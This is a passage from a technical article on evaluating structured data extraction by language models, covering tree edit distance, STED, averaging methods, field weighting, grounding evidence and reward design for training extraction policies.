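| Paths, F1 | 0.67 | 0.40 |
| Recursion, mean at each level | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Tree edit distance | 0.64 | 0.76 |

Misplacing three values instead of one lowers the path score, leaves the recursive score unchanged and raises the edit score. Moving the larger address would take 16 edits, but leaving it in place and swapping both the labels "seller" and "buyer" and the two company names takes four. It takes four however long the address is, while the tree grows to 17 nodes.

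The shortcut works because JEDI can rename keys. *Tree edit distance for hierarchical data compatible with HMIL paradigm* (Šopík and Strenáčik, 2022) defines a distance that compares two values only if their keys match, and that inserts or deletes whole branches. With unit costs, this distance rises from 2 to 8 when the address has three fields. It suits extraction better because the schema fixes the keys.

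### Why exact tree edit distance is hard to compute

In JSON, the order of keys in an object has no meaning, but the order of elements in a list does, and JEDI follows this rule. Putting the buyer before the seller adds no edits, while swapping the two rope lines counts as four edits, two for the quantities and two for the amounts. Leaving out the first value of a list counts as only one edit, because JEDI doesn't match elements by position. Šopík and Strenáčik ignore the order of lists because they consider it often irrelevant in practice.

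Hütter and colleagues prove that finding the smallest number of edits is NP-hard if the edits can rearrange the tree freely, so no known algorithm does it in polynomial time. They therefore add a "document-preserving" restriction, which prevents values from two separate sub-objects from being mixed together in one.

The restriction also makes the distance grow with the size of the mistake. Suppose a model swaps the goods of two deliveries. Without the restriction, a few edits could remove the nodes that hold each delivery together and build new ones around the existing pieces. In a schematic example from the paper, this takes eight edits however large the pieces are. With the restriction, the distance is as large as if the misplaced pieces were deleted and reinserted. The restriction doesn't prevent the swap of seller and buyer above, because that swap keeps each company's values together.

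An algorithm can calculate the restricted distance from the bottom of the trees upwards. For each pair of nodes, one from each tree, it takes whichever of three options gives the smallest distance: delete one node, insert the other, or match them and pair up their children. The time grows roughly with n² d log d, where n is the number of nodes and d is the largest number of children any node has. A faster version first checks whether pairing up the children could give the smallest distance and skips many of the pairings that can't, which saves up to about 90% of the time. An invoice with 2,000 lines still has about 14,000 nodes, so nearly 200 million pairs. That is acceptable for a test but slow for a reward that has to score many attempts at each document.

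### What STED adds

Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *STED and Consistency Scoring*, modify tree edit distance to recognize similar meanings. STED (Semantic Tree Edit Distance) compares field names and text values with embeddings, so `user_name` and `userName` count as nearly the same key. At every level, it pairs children by optimal assignment and converts the distance to a similarity. It ignores the order of lists. In an example on the project's code page, Amazon Science's *STED and Consistency Scoring*, two objects score 0.865 when they have the same name and age but one has the city "New York" and the other has the location "NYC".

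To test the measure, Wang, Yu and colleagues made 2,400 variants of 75 JSON samples, making one kind of change at a time. For the gradual changes, they varied the share of modified content from 10% to 100%. They compared the measure with others, including ordinary tree edit distance, which in their version ignores values, and BERTScore, which compares texts by embeddings.

| Change | Tree edit distance | STED | BERTScore |
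|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of field names replaced by equivalents | 0.942 | 0.903 | 0.996 |
| All field names replaced by equivalents | 0.759 | 0.856 | 0.988 |
| Nested fields flattened | 0.000 | 0.051 | 0.897 |
| Flat fields grouped into objects | 0.506 | 0.000 | 0.989 |
| Values paraphrased | 1.000 | 0.981 | 0.960 |
| Meaning of values changed | 1.000 | 0.954 | 0.958 |

STED tolerates renamed fields better than ordinary tree edit distance, and it gives almost no credit when the nesting changes. This suits its main purpose of checking whether a model returns the same structure each time. In extraction with a fixed schema, though, a validator already catches most nesting changes.

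For checking values, the last two rows matter more. Changing the meaning lowers the score by only 0.027 more than a harmless paraphrase does, and the two sets of scores overlap. No variant with a changed meaning scored below 0.83. A threshold that rejected most of these variants would therefore also reject many correct paraphrases. Renaming every field, which changes no facts, lowers the score more than changing what the values mean.

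STED may also penalize missing records only lightly. It multiplies the difference in length between two lists by 0.1. If that is the only penalty for missing records, an otherwise perfect list with half its records missing scores 0.95. Another formula in the paper applies the full penalty for a deletion, so it is worth testing the code on a shortened list before using STED as a reward.

### Records that refer to each other

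Some documents contain links between records. A statement might list deliveries and payments, with each payment referring to a delivery by number. If the page doesn't print those numbers, the model has to make them up, and 90 and 91 are as good as 1 and 2. Comparing the output to the answer key path by path marks every reference wrong if the two use different numbers, even if all the links are right.

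Drchal's scorer first matches the numbers in the output to those in the answer key, then uses these matches to compare the references. Finding the exact matches is as hard as deciding whether two networks have the same shape, so the scorer uses a fast approximation. It also lists the errors by how much each one lowers the score. Drchal used the score and this list to guide a program that rewrites prompts, which either helped or made no difference on every dataset.

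### Four ways to average

A scorer still has to combine its results into one number. It can pool all the cells so that each counts equally, or average over the schema's fields so that a table column counts once however many rows it has. It can also average over documents or report the share of documents that are entirely correct.

Suppose an invoice uses the original Harbour schema, with seven single fields and three columns, but has 2,000 lines. It has 6,007 cells, of which the single fields make up 0.12%. A model that gets all seven wrong, including the invoice number, seller, date and total, still scores 99.88% if the table is right. Misreading three whole rows would lower the score more, because they contain nine cells.

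Now suppose three systems extract this invoice and nine others the size of Harbour's, with 16 cells each.

- System A gets every table right but four of the seven single fields wrong in every document.
- System B gets all the single fields right. It misreads one line cell in each short invoice and stops after 200 rows of the long one.
- System C gets seven short invoices entirely right and returns nothing for the other three documents.

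The table uses the share of the key's cells that are correct.

| Average | System A | System B | System C |
|---|---|---|---|
| All cells pooled | 99.3% | 12.1% | 1.8% |
| Mean per document | 77.5% | 85.4% | 70.0% |
| Mean per field, then per document | 60.0% | 94.3% | 70.0% |
| Documents entirely correct | 0% | 0% | 70.0% |

Each row ranks the systems differently. A company that pays invoices automatically might prefer C, because seven of its documents need no correction and the three failures are obvious. Someone building a price database from the lines would prefer A.

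Published benchmarks mix these methods. Zhang and colleagues pool the cells within each document and then average over documents, so a long table can dominate its own document's score but not the benchmark's. Ferguson and colleagues pool schema fields over all documents, which gives a filing with 369 fields 28 times the weight of a credit agreement with 13. The overall pass rate they report, 4.6%, would be about 25% if every document counted equally, but the six models would stay in the same order.

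Singh and colleagues weight records by the complexity of their schema (1 for easy, 2 for medium, 3 for hard) because they expect real extraction tasks to have mostly complex schemas. But their test has far more text records than any other kind, so text still accounts for 93% of the total weight and meeting recordings for 2.5%. Improving by ten percentage points on recordings would raise a model's overall score by only a quarter of a point.

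### What each average rewards in training

GRPO compares attempts at the same document, so the choice between pooling and averaging over documents mainly affects which version of the policy a developer keeps, but how a scorer combines cells within a document affects every update.

When the score pools all cells, a policy gains most from long, easy tables. If attempts at the 2,000-line invoice typically differ by 20 misread table cells, those differences largely determine which attempts score above average. Getting the invoice total right adds only one correct cell, so training does little to improve the policy on that field.

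A mean per field has the opposite weakness. Each column counts for a tenth of the score, so leaving out the last 200 rows lowers it by only three percentage points. A policy could score well by reading the top of the page carefully and neglecting the table.

Rewarding only perfect documents removes both problems but provides almost no signal on long ones. If a policy gets each cell right 99.9% of the time and its errors are independent, only about one attempt in 400 at the long invoice is perfect, so all 16 attempts in a group will usually score zero.

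Some scores also give credit for structure without content. The original Harbour answer key has 38 nodes when represented as a JEDI tree. An output with the right keys, three line records and null for every value matches 24 of them and scores 0.63. In Singh and colleagues' benchmark, the overall score equals the mean of seven measures, four of which check only validity, types and whether the expected fields are present. The output from the first section with all sixteen cells wrong would score about 0.59 on this benchmark.

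This affects the published ranking. GPT-5.4 comes first overall with 0.870, ahead of GLM-4.7 with 0.861. But GLM-4.7 has a higher share of exact values (80.4% against 79.8%) and perfect responses (50.8% against 46.9%). GPT-5.4 leads because it returns valid, complete structures slightly more often.

Zhao and colleagues avoid this problem by reporting structure and content separately. The structure scores are usually higher. On nested data, for example, DeepSeek-V3.1 scores 0.93 on tree edit distance and 0.84 on path-value pairs. Some of that difference comes from the formulas, though, because a Jaccard similarity of 0.84 corresponds to an F1 of about 0.91.

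### Weighting fields by the cost of an error

A weighted average lets a costly field count for more. If field i has score sᵢ and weight wᵢ, the total is

weighted score = Σ wᵢsᵢ / Σ wᵢ.

Stickler, an open-source scorer from Amazon's AWS Labs, works this way. In its *Getting Started* example, a shipment number has a weight of 3 because a wrong number would send packages to the wrong warehouse.

Weights do little to offset the length of a long table if the scorer applies them to individual cells rather than to column averages. On the 2,000-line invoice, giving each single field a weight of 3 and each table cell a weight of 1 raises the single fields' share of the pooled score from 0.12% to only 0.35%. If the scorer averages each column first and then applies the same weights, the single fields' share is 87.5%.

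Such weights can be criticized as arbitrary, because it is hard to justify counting a shipment number three times as much as another field rather than twice or ten times. For this reason, Zhao and colleagues weight every edit equally, and they describe the result as general and unbiased.

Equal weights are also a choice, and few people who pay invoices would choose them. Weights are easier to defend when they come from actual costs. If a wrong total costs £50 to correct and a wrong description costs £1, weights of 50 and 1 make the weighted error proportional to the expected cost per document. A company can estimate these costs for its own work. The users of a public benchmark have different costs, so it seems better to publish the accuracy of each field and let readers apply their own weights. Doubling and halving each weight shows whether a ranking depends on the exact numbers.

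Weights also increase the effect of a lax comparison. AWS Labs' *Best Practices* suggests a similarity threshold between 0.8 and 0.9 for dates and amounts. With edit similarity, the lower end of that range accepts near misses such as 18.00 for 78.00, and a high weight then gives a policy a larger reward for the wrong amount. A field with a weight close to zero barely affects the reward, so the policy can neglect it.

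### Outputs that are invalid or missing

Some outputs can't be scored field by field because they are invalid JSON or empty. A scorer can give them zero, leave them out of the average, or try to recover data from the text.

Excluding invalid outputs inflates the score of a system that fails on hard documents. On Contextual AI's ExtractBench, the pass rate is 4.6% with invalid outputs counted as zero, while the reported accuracy on valid outputs is 72.9%. Ferguson and colleagues warn that the valid outputs come mostly from easier cases, so fixing the formatting of the others wouldn't necessarily make them as accurate. GPT-5 has the highest accuracy on valid outputs, 80.4%, but ranks fourth of six when all documents are counted. It returned valid JSON for 13 of the 35 documents, and ten of those were credit agreements, the easiest kind.

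How missing outputs are scored can also change which system ranks first. Zhang and colleagues give them zero, so Claude Code with Opus 4.8 ranks sixth of 14, with 87.1%. It returned 336 of the 370 documents, so its average on those alone is about 95.9%, which would put it just ahead of LlamaIndex's own product, which returned everything and scored 95.6%, and into first place. Most of Claude Code's missing outputs were due to limits on capacity or schema size, so excluding them would remove many of the largest forms from its average but not from LlamaIndex's.

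Even when failures are counted as empty, the score depends on how F1 is averaged. In *news-crawler-LM* (2026), which tests small models on extracting data from news pages, one model returned valid JSON 64.4% of the time. Its F1 was 0.786 on valid outputs and 0.595 on all outputs. Averaging F1 over documents, with zero for each failure, would give 0.51. The reported score is probably higher because the paper pools the fields before calculating F1, so an empty output lowers recall but not precision.

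A score of zero can be too harsh when the fault is trivial. Of the 103 invalid outputs in Contextual AI's test, 31 failed because of a trailing comma, which a simple program could remove. If the software that will use the data makes such repairs, the scorer should too. Basu Bir and colleagues fall back on comparing the raw text, which is riskier because it can reward an output that no program can read.

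A refusal is arguably better than a wrong answer. If Claude Code rejects a tax form, a person or another system can process it, whereas a wrong value may go unnoticed. A benchmark can allow for this by reporting both the average that counts failures as zero and the share of documents returned. To compare accuracy alone, it can score two systems only on the documents both returned, so that neither benefits from skipping the hard ones.

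## Grounding a value in the source document

Grounding means tying an extracted value to the place in the document that supports it. The model or a second program returns evidence with each value, such as a quote, a page number or a box around a few words. An answer key can confirm that the Harbour total is 78.00, but not that the model took the number from the right line. Evidence is most useful when a company processes new invoices, because it has no answer key for them. A clerk can use the evidence to go straight to the right line and check a value in seconds.

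### Right values and supported values

The table shows four answers for the Harbour total, each with the line that the model cites as evidence.

| Value | Cited line | Value is right | Value is on the invoice | Value is in the cited line | Cited line is the right one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 78.00 | Total | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 78.00 | Subtotal | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| 65.00 | Subtotal | No | Yes | Yes | No |
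| 87.00 | Total | No | No | No | Yes |

The first answer is right and supported. The second is also right, but its supporting line contains a different number, so the clerk may "correct" the answer to 65.00. The third is wrong and the hardest to catch without an answer key, because the quote is real and contains the value. In the last answer, the model found the right place but swapped two digits, so the value appears nowhere on the page.

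*Problem Solved?* (2025), a study of extraction from documents with complex layouts, found both kinds of wrong value. In one case a model returned 1992-04-24, which wasn't in the document, instead of 1992-04-21. In another it chose 2016-10-31 as the filing date although the right date, 2016-10-08, was available.

*ExStrucTiny* (Sibue, Muñoz Garza and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 304 extraction tasks, asking for the text, page and bounding box of every value. Models that extracted the right text often gave the wrong location for it.

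Grounding can't show that the document is true. Wang (2026), in *A Registry-Bound LLM Pipeline for Evidence-Grounded Trait Extraction*, collected 5.5 million trait values for plants and animals, nearly all with a quote, from texts written by another language model. If that model was wrong about a plant's toxicity, an exact quote would still support a false value.

### Searching the text for the value

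The simplest check is to search the document's text for the extracted string. A scan has to go through OCR first. In the correct Harbour output, 12 of the 14 values pass. The date fails because the invoice has 03/04/2026 instead of 2026-04-03, and the currency fails because "GBP" isn't printed on it.

The first section includes an output with all sixteen cells wrong. The search rejects 12 of those values but accepts the subtotal, the two quantities of 20 taken from "20 m", and the quantity 5, because that digit occurs in 65.00. Matching only whole words would reject the 5 but not the other three.

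Hemmer and colleagues, who used this check to filter receipts, point out two more weaknesses. An address or a long item name may not form one continuous string in the OCR text. If the OCR software misreads a character that the model reads correctly from the image, the check also rejects the right value.

The check suits some kinds of field better than others. *VERDICT* (2026), a paper on extracting chemical structures, found 216 of 235 extracted numbers word for word in the source articles, but only 320 of 393 compound names. Another 15 numbers were in the article but in the wrong field of the output. The paper correctly counts these as traceable, but they are still extraction errors.

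Normalizing the extracted value and the document text before the search lets 2026-04-03 match 03/04/2026 in the document, if the program knows that the document puts the day first. Jin and colleagues normalize both by field type and collect every match. They treat zero matches as a strong sign of error and several matches as ambiguous.

Without enough normalization, the search misses many correct values. In one test, *VERDICT* (Harikrishnan, Vignesh and colleagues, 2026; unrelated to the other paper of the same name) found no match for 7.5% of the fields. In one currency column, 688 of 1,263 values had no match because the extraction model had rewritten them in a standard form.

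Repeated values cause the opposite problem. *BoundingDocs* (Giovannini, Coppini and colleagues, 2025) searched document pages for the text of known answers and accepted every match as a valid location. About 20% of the answers appeared more than once on the same page. When the researchers checked 172 of these by hand, 38% had at least one match that was unrelated to the question, which suggests that about 7% of all the annotations have this fault. Numbers were the worst of the common answer types, with only 15 of 32 free of unrelated matches.

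Position can help choose between matches. Jin and colleagues measure the distance from a value to the nearest label, usually the word to its left, and compare it with the distances in similar documents. An amount from the middle of a table would look unlikely to be an invoice total. But the method doesn't use the label's text. On the Harbour invoice, 65.00 is about as far from "Subtotal" as 78.00 is from "Total", so this measure alone would hardly distinguish them.

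### Quotes and character offsets

A model can identify one occurrence of a value by giving character offsets, the positions in the text where the evidence starts and ends. In the string "Invoice INV-20481", counting from zero, the number starts at position 8 and ends just before position 17. A program extracts those characters and compares them with the value. Offsets can distinguish the two lines for "Rope 20 m", which a plain search can't.

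Character offsets are fragile, because one extra space earlier in the text shifts every later position, and a second OCR run may produce slightly different text. Language models also tend to miscount characters. It is usually easier to ask the model for a quote and have a program find its position.

The result of that search needn't be pass or fail, since a real quote with the wrong location is a smaller fault than an invented one. *TASCopilot* (2026), an assistant for neutron-scattering experiments, distinguishes between text found in the cited passage, text found elsewhere in the paper, approximate matches and text it can't find.

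Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Meet Vibration Testing for LEO Constellation Satellites*, show that quote checks can accept wrong values and reject correct ones. Two models filled in 76 fields from Chinese records of a satellite test and gave a quote for every value. A program then checked whether each quote appeared in the records and whether its numbers and units matched the value.

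In the records, 65 g (65 times the acceleration of gravity) is the response limit, but one model also returned it as the threshold for aborting the test. The check accepted this error because the model's quote appeared in the records and contained 65 g. Only an extra rule requiring the quote to mention aborting removed the error. A similar rule for invoices could require the word "Total" next to the total, but it would reject a correct total labeled "Amount due".

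Over ten runs, the full set of rules removed 61 values, of which 53 were correct. Most of these had shortened or incomplete quotes. Since each record has 64 fields with a value, the rules rejected roughly 8% of the correct values. There were few errors, so false rejects outnumbered them. Wu and colleagues reduced the problem by accepting quotes with an ellipsis if every fragment occurs in order, and by asking the model again about fields that still failed.

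Quote checks also miss omissions. When the researchers removed one of the test axes from an otherwise correct output, the remaining quotes were still real, and only a comparison with the second model revealed the omission. Similarly, a Harbour output that left out the shackles could still have perfect quotes for both rope lines.

Wang's pipeline applied a simpler filter to far more data. It rejected 9.46% of candidate values because their quotes weren't exact substrings of the source. The filter should have left only exact quotes, but a later audit found that just 90.12% of the stored values with a quote had one that matched the source exactly, so even a simple string check needs testing. Wang also checked 100 stored values and judged that every quote supported its value, but no second person rated them.

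### Pages and boxes

A page check compares the cited page with the one in the answer key. It works for scans and needs no character counting, and it saves a reviewer a lot of time on a 200-page filing. On the one-page Harbour invoice it is useless, because every answer that cites page 1 passes.

A box gives a more exact location. The usual measure of agreement between two boxes is intersection over union (IoU), which *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), an introduction to models that read images, defines as

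IoU = area covered by both boxes / area covered by at least one box.

It is 1 for identical boxes and 0 for boxes that don't touch. Scorers commonly accept a box if IoU is at least 0.5.

Suppose the page measures 1,000 by 1,000 units, and the true box around the Harbour total is 60 units wide and 20 high, an area of 1,200. A model returns a box of the same size, but 10 units too far right and 5 too low. The overlap is 50 × 15 = 750 and the union is 1,200 + 1,200 − 750 = 1,650, so IoU is 0.45 and the box fails, even though a clerk would still find the number at once.

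A box around the whole line, 300 units wide, would also fail. Its area is 6,000, so its IoU is only 0.20, but it contains the true box and may still be useful evidence. A box around just "INV-2" would pass for the invoice number because it covers about five ninths of the true box, so a passing score doesn't guarantee that the box contains the full value.

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did best of the models tested in ExStrucTiny. It gave the right page for 84.3% of values, but its mean IoU was only 14.4%. It scored 74.8% on a more lenient measure of how close the boxes were, so its boxes were probably often near the right text without covering it well. The models tested date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

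A separate model can also locate the evidence after extraction. Harikrishnan and colleagues gave Qwen3-VL-4B, a small open model, a document image and the values another model had extracted, and asked it to return a bounding box for each value. They compared it with a text search that used position to choose between matches. The table shows the percentage of fields with a correct box, where correct means an IoU of at least 0.4.

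| Method | Invoices and mixed business pages | Shareholder notices | Foreign-agent filings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text search | 56.5 | 68.6 | 66.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B before training | 42.1 | 1.9 | 42.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B after training | 85.2 | 58.6 | 69.9 |

The documents in the first column came from the same collections as the training documents, so the other two columns are the fairer test. Text search still does best on the shareholder notices, which are printed forms that contain the extracted values verbatim. The best method therefore depends on whether the schema requires text as printed or standardized values.

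### Does the passage support the value?

A stricter check is whether the cited passage supports this value for this field. *BatteryLake* (2026), a system for collecting data on battery ageing, makes this a formal condition. The quote must occur in the source and must entail the value, meaning that if the quote is true, the value has to be right. "Subtotal 65.00" entails a value of 65.00 for the subtotal field but not for the total field.

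A program can't usually test entailment, so developers give the task to a language model. This judge receives a passage instead of the answer key used by the judges in the section on comparing values. The entailment test is necessary even after a quote check. In *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), models wrote medical claims with quotes. Among claims with at least one quote that occurred in the source, a judge found strict support for only 36% to 79%, depending on which model wrote them. By a lenient standard, the range was 83% to 100%. Longer claims generally had weaker support, so short extracted values may do better.

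Judges also accept passages that only match the topic. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) tested models on legal citations that pointed to the wrong page of the right case. When models accepted a wrong citation, they asserted about two thirds of the time that the page directly or expressly supported the statement. In the hardest set, when GPT-5 wrongly accepted a citation for a statement that included a direct quote, the quoted words were missing from the cited page 92% of the time. A string search would have caught those cases, so it makes sense to run one before calling a judge.

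False rejects are common too. *Peerify* (2026) includes a set of claims that are all supported by the research papers they came from. In a sample of 150 errors on this set, 91.3% occurred because the judging model was too strict or because the search step hadn't given it the right passage. A judge would also lack the passage it needs if it received only the quote "03/04/2026" and had to decide whether the Harbour date is 3 April.

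The published error rates for judges mostly come from other tasks. For *LLMpedia* (2026), which checks encyclopedia claims, a human expert reviewed a sample of 129 verdicts of all kinds from a judge and agreed with 88% to 94% of the "supported" and "insufficient" ones. Wu and colleagues tested schema fields, but did not restrict the judge to a quote. Their two models reviewed each other's output against the records. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash caught five of seven errors with no false alarms, while Qwen-plus caught neither of two errors and objected to 13 correct fields. Nine errors are too few to tell us much about judges in general, but the results show how much the choice of judge can matter.

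*Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* (2026) proposes a test that needs no judge. The test reruns the extraction on the cited passage alone, and the evidence counts as verifiable if the answer stays the same. The evidence is minimal if removing any sentence changes the answer, which prevents a model from citing the whole document. The weakness is that a model may repeat its mistake. Given only "Subtotal 65.00", it might well return 65.00 as the total again.

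### Values that the page doesn't print

Many schemas have fields whose values do not appear on the page in the required form. The table gives examples for the Harbour invoice. The rope spending and expense category are extra fields for illustration.

| Field | Value | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Currency | GBP | "£" and "Bristol, UK" |
| Invoice date | 2026-04-03 | "03/04/2026" and "Bristol, UK" |
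| Spending on rope | 45.00 | The amounts 30.00 and 15.00, and both rope descriptions |
| Expense category | Boat equipment | The line descriptions |
| Due date | null | No single passage |

One view is that every extracted value should be traceable to a span, a continuous piece of the source text. *Comparability in the public olfactory record* (2026), a paper on smell data, argues that each value taken from text should carry its source sentence, so that a reader can check it without running any software. It describes extraction at scale without evidence as "a way of manufacturing confident errors quickly". A strict span rule is also practical because a program can enforce it with little computation and it catches most invented values.

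The reply is that inference is part of the task. *From Chaos to Clarity* (2026) notes that when extracting data from medical papers, facts such as the timing of a dose are often implicit and spread over the text, tables and captions. A rule that accepts only printed strings would reject these facts and the Harbour currency code. Benchmarks built on such a rule can't test inference. Giovannini and colleagues, for instance, removed every question whose answer wasn't in the text, because the answer had no location to record.

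The two positions are easier to reconcile if evidence can consist of several spans. *From Chaos to Clarity* itself requires supporting sentences for high-level decisions. For the Harbour currency, the evidence would be the pound sign and the address, which is needed because several countries have a currency called the pound and use the same sign. A reviewer can check both of these premises and the step from them to GBP.

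A scorer has to distinguish the premises of an inferred value, which are all necessary, from alternative sources for a value, any one of which is enough. In LlamaIndex's ExtractBench, Zhang and colleagues list several alternative boxes for some values, such as a drug name that appears in the title and again in a dosage table. If a scorer treated the pound sign and the address as alternatives, a model could cite only "Bristol, UK" and get full credit for the currency.

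One solution is to calculate F1 over the premises. Citing only the line with the pound sign gives a precision of 1 and a recall of 1/2, for an F1 of 0.67. Citing all eight printed lines of the invoice gives a recall of 1 but a precision of 2/8, for an F1 of 0.40. The people who write the answer key must then agree on the premises, which takes more work than marking one box.

Inferred values are easier to verify when they can be recalculated from the source. *Value-level data provenance in an electronic laboratory notebook* (2026) describes software that labels each value as read from a file, derived, entered by hand or of unknown origin. For a derived value, it stores the formula, and an automated check later reruns it on the original files. This would work for the 45.00 spent on rope, and for the date if the schema also keeps the printed version. An expense category has no formula, so a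 person or a judge still has to decide whether the descriptions support it.

For most schemas, a mixed rule seems best, with a single span required for names, identifiers and printed amounts, and a set of premises for the few fields that need inference. Rewarding verbatim matches for every field during training can also teach a policy to copy instead of interpret.

### Evidence for a null

Justifying a null takes evidence about the whole document. The Harbour due date, for example, is missing only if no line gives it. Most benchmarks avoid this problem. Zhang and colleagues require no box for a null or an unticked checkbox. Their grounding precision also excludes citations for fields with no box in the answer key, so inventing a source for a blank field lowers the value score but not the grounding score.

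Sibue and colleagues distinguish two kinds of missing value. If a form has a "Due date" label with an empty space beside it, the model returns an empty string and the location of that space. If the document has no such field, the model returns null for the text, page and box. A reviewer can check the first answer by looking at the empty space, but has to search the document to check the second.

A system could make that search easier to check by recording which pages it read and which terms it looked for. For the due date, the terms might include "due", "payable" and "net 30". None of these appears on the Harbour invoice, which supports the null. A search for "VAT" would find the tax amount, so the record would need to show that this match isn't a registration number. Such a list can't cover every wording, and the search would miss any term that the OCR software misread. Agreement with a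 second model adds some assurance, since it may find a value that the first one missed.

### Grounding in LlamaIndex's ExtractBench

Zhang and colleagues give credit for grounding only if the value is also correct. For the word-level score, the cited box must also be on the right page and overlap an accepted box with an IoU of at least 0.5. For the page-level score, the right page is enough. They calculate both as F1, using only documents with verified boxes. The value scores in the table cover all documents, so the columns aren't exactly comparable.

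| System | Value F1 | Page-level F1 | Word-level F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LlamaExtract Agentic Plus | 95.6 | 84.9 | 46.4 |
| Reducto Deep Extract | 90.4 | 71.7 | 43.3 |
| LlamaExtract Agentic | 89.5 | 66.1 | 44.1 |
| LlamaExtract Cost-Effective | 86.8 | 64.2 | 40.4 |
| Extend Max Context | 86.3 | 48.9 | 25.1 |
| Datalab | 64.5 | 48.5 | 2.0 |
| The other eight systems | 47.9 to 93.6 | 0 | 0 |

The best system's score for boxes is only a little over half its score for pages. Part of the gap probably comes from the strict overlap rule. The true boxes fit tightly around a word or short phrase, so a system that marks the whole table cell can fail even though a reviewer would find the value. The paper doesn't report a score at a lower overlap threshold, which would show how much of the gap the rule explains. The rule is a less likely explanation for Extend's drop on longer documents. Extend's word-level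 score falls from 33.9% on documents of up to 10 pages to 0.2% on those of 11 to 50 pages, and its page-level score falls as well.

The other eight systems scored zero because they returned no evidence, which doesn't show that they are unable to ground their values. They are general models, open extraction models and coding agents, none of which returns evidence by default. The benchmark's prompts for the commercial models and the agents ask only for JSON that matches the schema. When Sibue and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for pages and boxes, it returned both, and the pages were mostly right.

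LlamaIndex's own product leads on both measures, and the way the company made the boxes could favour some systems. For scanned forms, one extraction system proposed a box for each field, and a person then accepted, edited or redrew it. A reviewer may accept a box that is slightly too wide or too narrow, so a tested system that draws boxes in the same style could have an advantage. At word level, LlamaExtract Agentic Plus leads Reducto by 3.1 points, and a different box style might reverse that lead. Its 13.2-point lead at page level is less likely to depend on box style.

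## Copying source text instead of extracting

If a model returns "Invoice INV-20481" as the invoice number, it has found the right place on the page but copied the label along with the number. Verbatim copying is a fault when the model should have chosen a different value, trimmed the text or converted it. On the Harbour invoice, a model that gives the invoice date as the due date has chosen the wrong value, and one that returns "03/04/2026" where the schema asks for YYYY-MM-DD has failed to convert the date.

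Whether copying is correct depends on the field. Invoice numbers, seller names and line descriptions should be copied exactly. ReceiptBench has one field for the date as printed and another for its standard form, so "03/04/2026" is correct in the first but wrong in the second. A scorer therefore can't detect wrongly copied text by measuring how much of the output comes from the document.

### How much a copy scores

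The table shows scores for five outputs for the invoice number field. A containment check passes if the output contains the correct value, and an occurrence check passes if the output appears in the document. Token recall is the share of the correct value's words that the output includes.

| Output | Containment | Occurrence | Token recall | Token F1 | Edit similarity | ANLS* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
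| INV-20481 | Pass | Pass | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Invoice INV-20481 | Pass | Pass | 1 | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| The whole printed line | Pass | Pass | 1 | 0.40 | 0.27 | 0 |
| The whole page | Pass | Pass | 1 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0 |
| m | Fail | Pass | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

"Invoice INV-20481" has 17 characters, and deleting eight of them leaves the correct number, so its edit similarity is 9/17, or 0.53. This is just above the threshold of 0.5 that Peer and colleagues set for ANLS*. Copying the whole page, which has 28 words and 157 characters (counting single spaces), lowers token F1 to 2/29 and edit similarity to 9/157. Containment, occurrence and token recall don't fall, so a policy rewarded with any of them isn't penalized for adding text. Exact match gives zero to every row but the first.

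The longer the correct value, the more surrounding text a model can copy and still get credit. If an output adds k characters to a correct value of n characters, its edit similarity is n/(n + k), so ANLS* gives credit as long as k is no greater than n. Copying the invoice's whole top line as the seller's name scores 20/33, or 0.61. Copying "Rope 20 m 2 30.00" as a line description scores 0.53, although the model hasn't separated the columns.

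### Rewarding any text that occurs in the document

An occurrence check tests only whether each extracted value appears in the document. It needs no answer key, which makes it appealing as a reward, but it accepts any span of the document, including the subtotal as the total or the invoice date as the due date. If the schema sets no patterns, an output with the letter "m" in every text field and the number 2 in every number field passes on every field. Matching only whole words doesn't prevent this, since both appear on the page as separate words.

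Requiring evidence doesn't stop a policy from copying source text instead of extracting if the evidence can be any length. If the scorer checks only that the quote is in the document and contains the value, a policy can quote the whole page every time, and every value printed on it passes. A box around the whole page likewise contains the true box around the total, but their intersection over union is only 0.0012, so a scorer using that measure would reject it.

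*SelfCite* (2025), a paper on getting models to cite the sentences that support their answers, includes a mild example of copying too much source text. Always choosing the candidate answer with the longest citations improved recall, but precision fell from 77.9% to 73.6% and the average citation grew from 83.5 to 139.8 tokens.

### The groundedness reward in EAGER

In *EAGER* (September 2026), Adjali, Liang and colleagues used an occurrence reward to train a seven-billion-parameter model to extract events. An event has a trigger word such as "attacked", a type, and arguments such as the attacker and the place. The task defines triggers and arguments as spans of the text, so every correct one appears in it verbatim, unlike the Harbour currency code.

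The basic reward combines an accuracy term based on six F1 scores with a format term that is 1 if the output parses. Adjali and colleagues added four other terms, one at a time and then all together. The F1 scores are averages over seven datasets.

| Reward | Formula of the added term | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy and format | – | 27.36 |
| + groundedness | (t + r) / 2 | 28.73 |
| + over-generation | max(0, 1 − excess / (E + A)) | 28.78 |
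| + coverage | [min(1, e/E) + min(1, a/A)] / 2 | 28.45 |
| + span precision | Mean over arguments, described below | 28.99 |
| All six terms | – | 30.79 |

Here t and r are the shares of the output's triggers and arguments that occur in the text. E and A are the numbers of events and arguments in the answer key, and e and a are the numbers in the output. The excess is how many events and arguments the output has beyond those in the key.

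Span precision penalizes inexact boundaries. It starts from the Jaccard similarity of the words in the two spans. If the output contains the whole correct span plus extra words, the score becomes

max(0, Jaccard similarity − extra words / words in the correct span).

"Invoice INV-20481" scores 1/2 − 1, which is negative and so counts as zero. "Harbour Supplies Ltd, Bristol" scores 3/4 − 1/3, or 0.42, as the seller's name, and adding ", UK" lowers the score to zero. The paper also sets the whole term to zero "when no overprediction occurs". Taken literally, this rule would score a perfect output lower than an output with a single span slightly too long, so the code is worth checking before reusing the formula.

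Groundedness, over-generation and coverage don't compare any words with the answer key. An output would get full marks on these three and on format if it had the right number of events and arguments, all of valid types, but filled them with arbitrary words from the text. Only the accuracy and span terms depend on whether the words are right.

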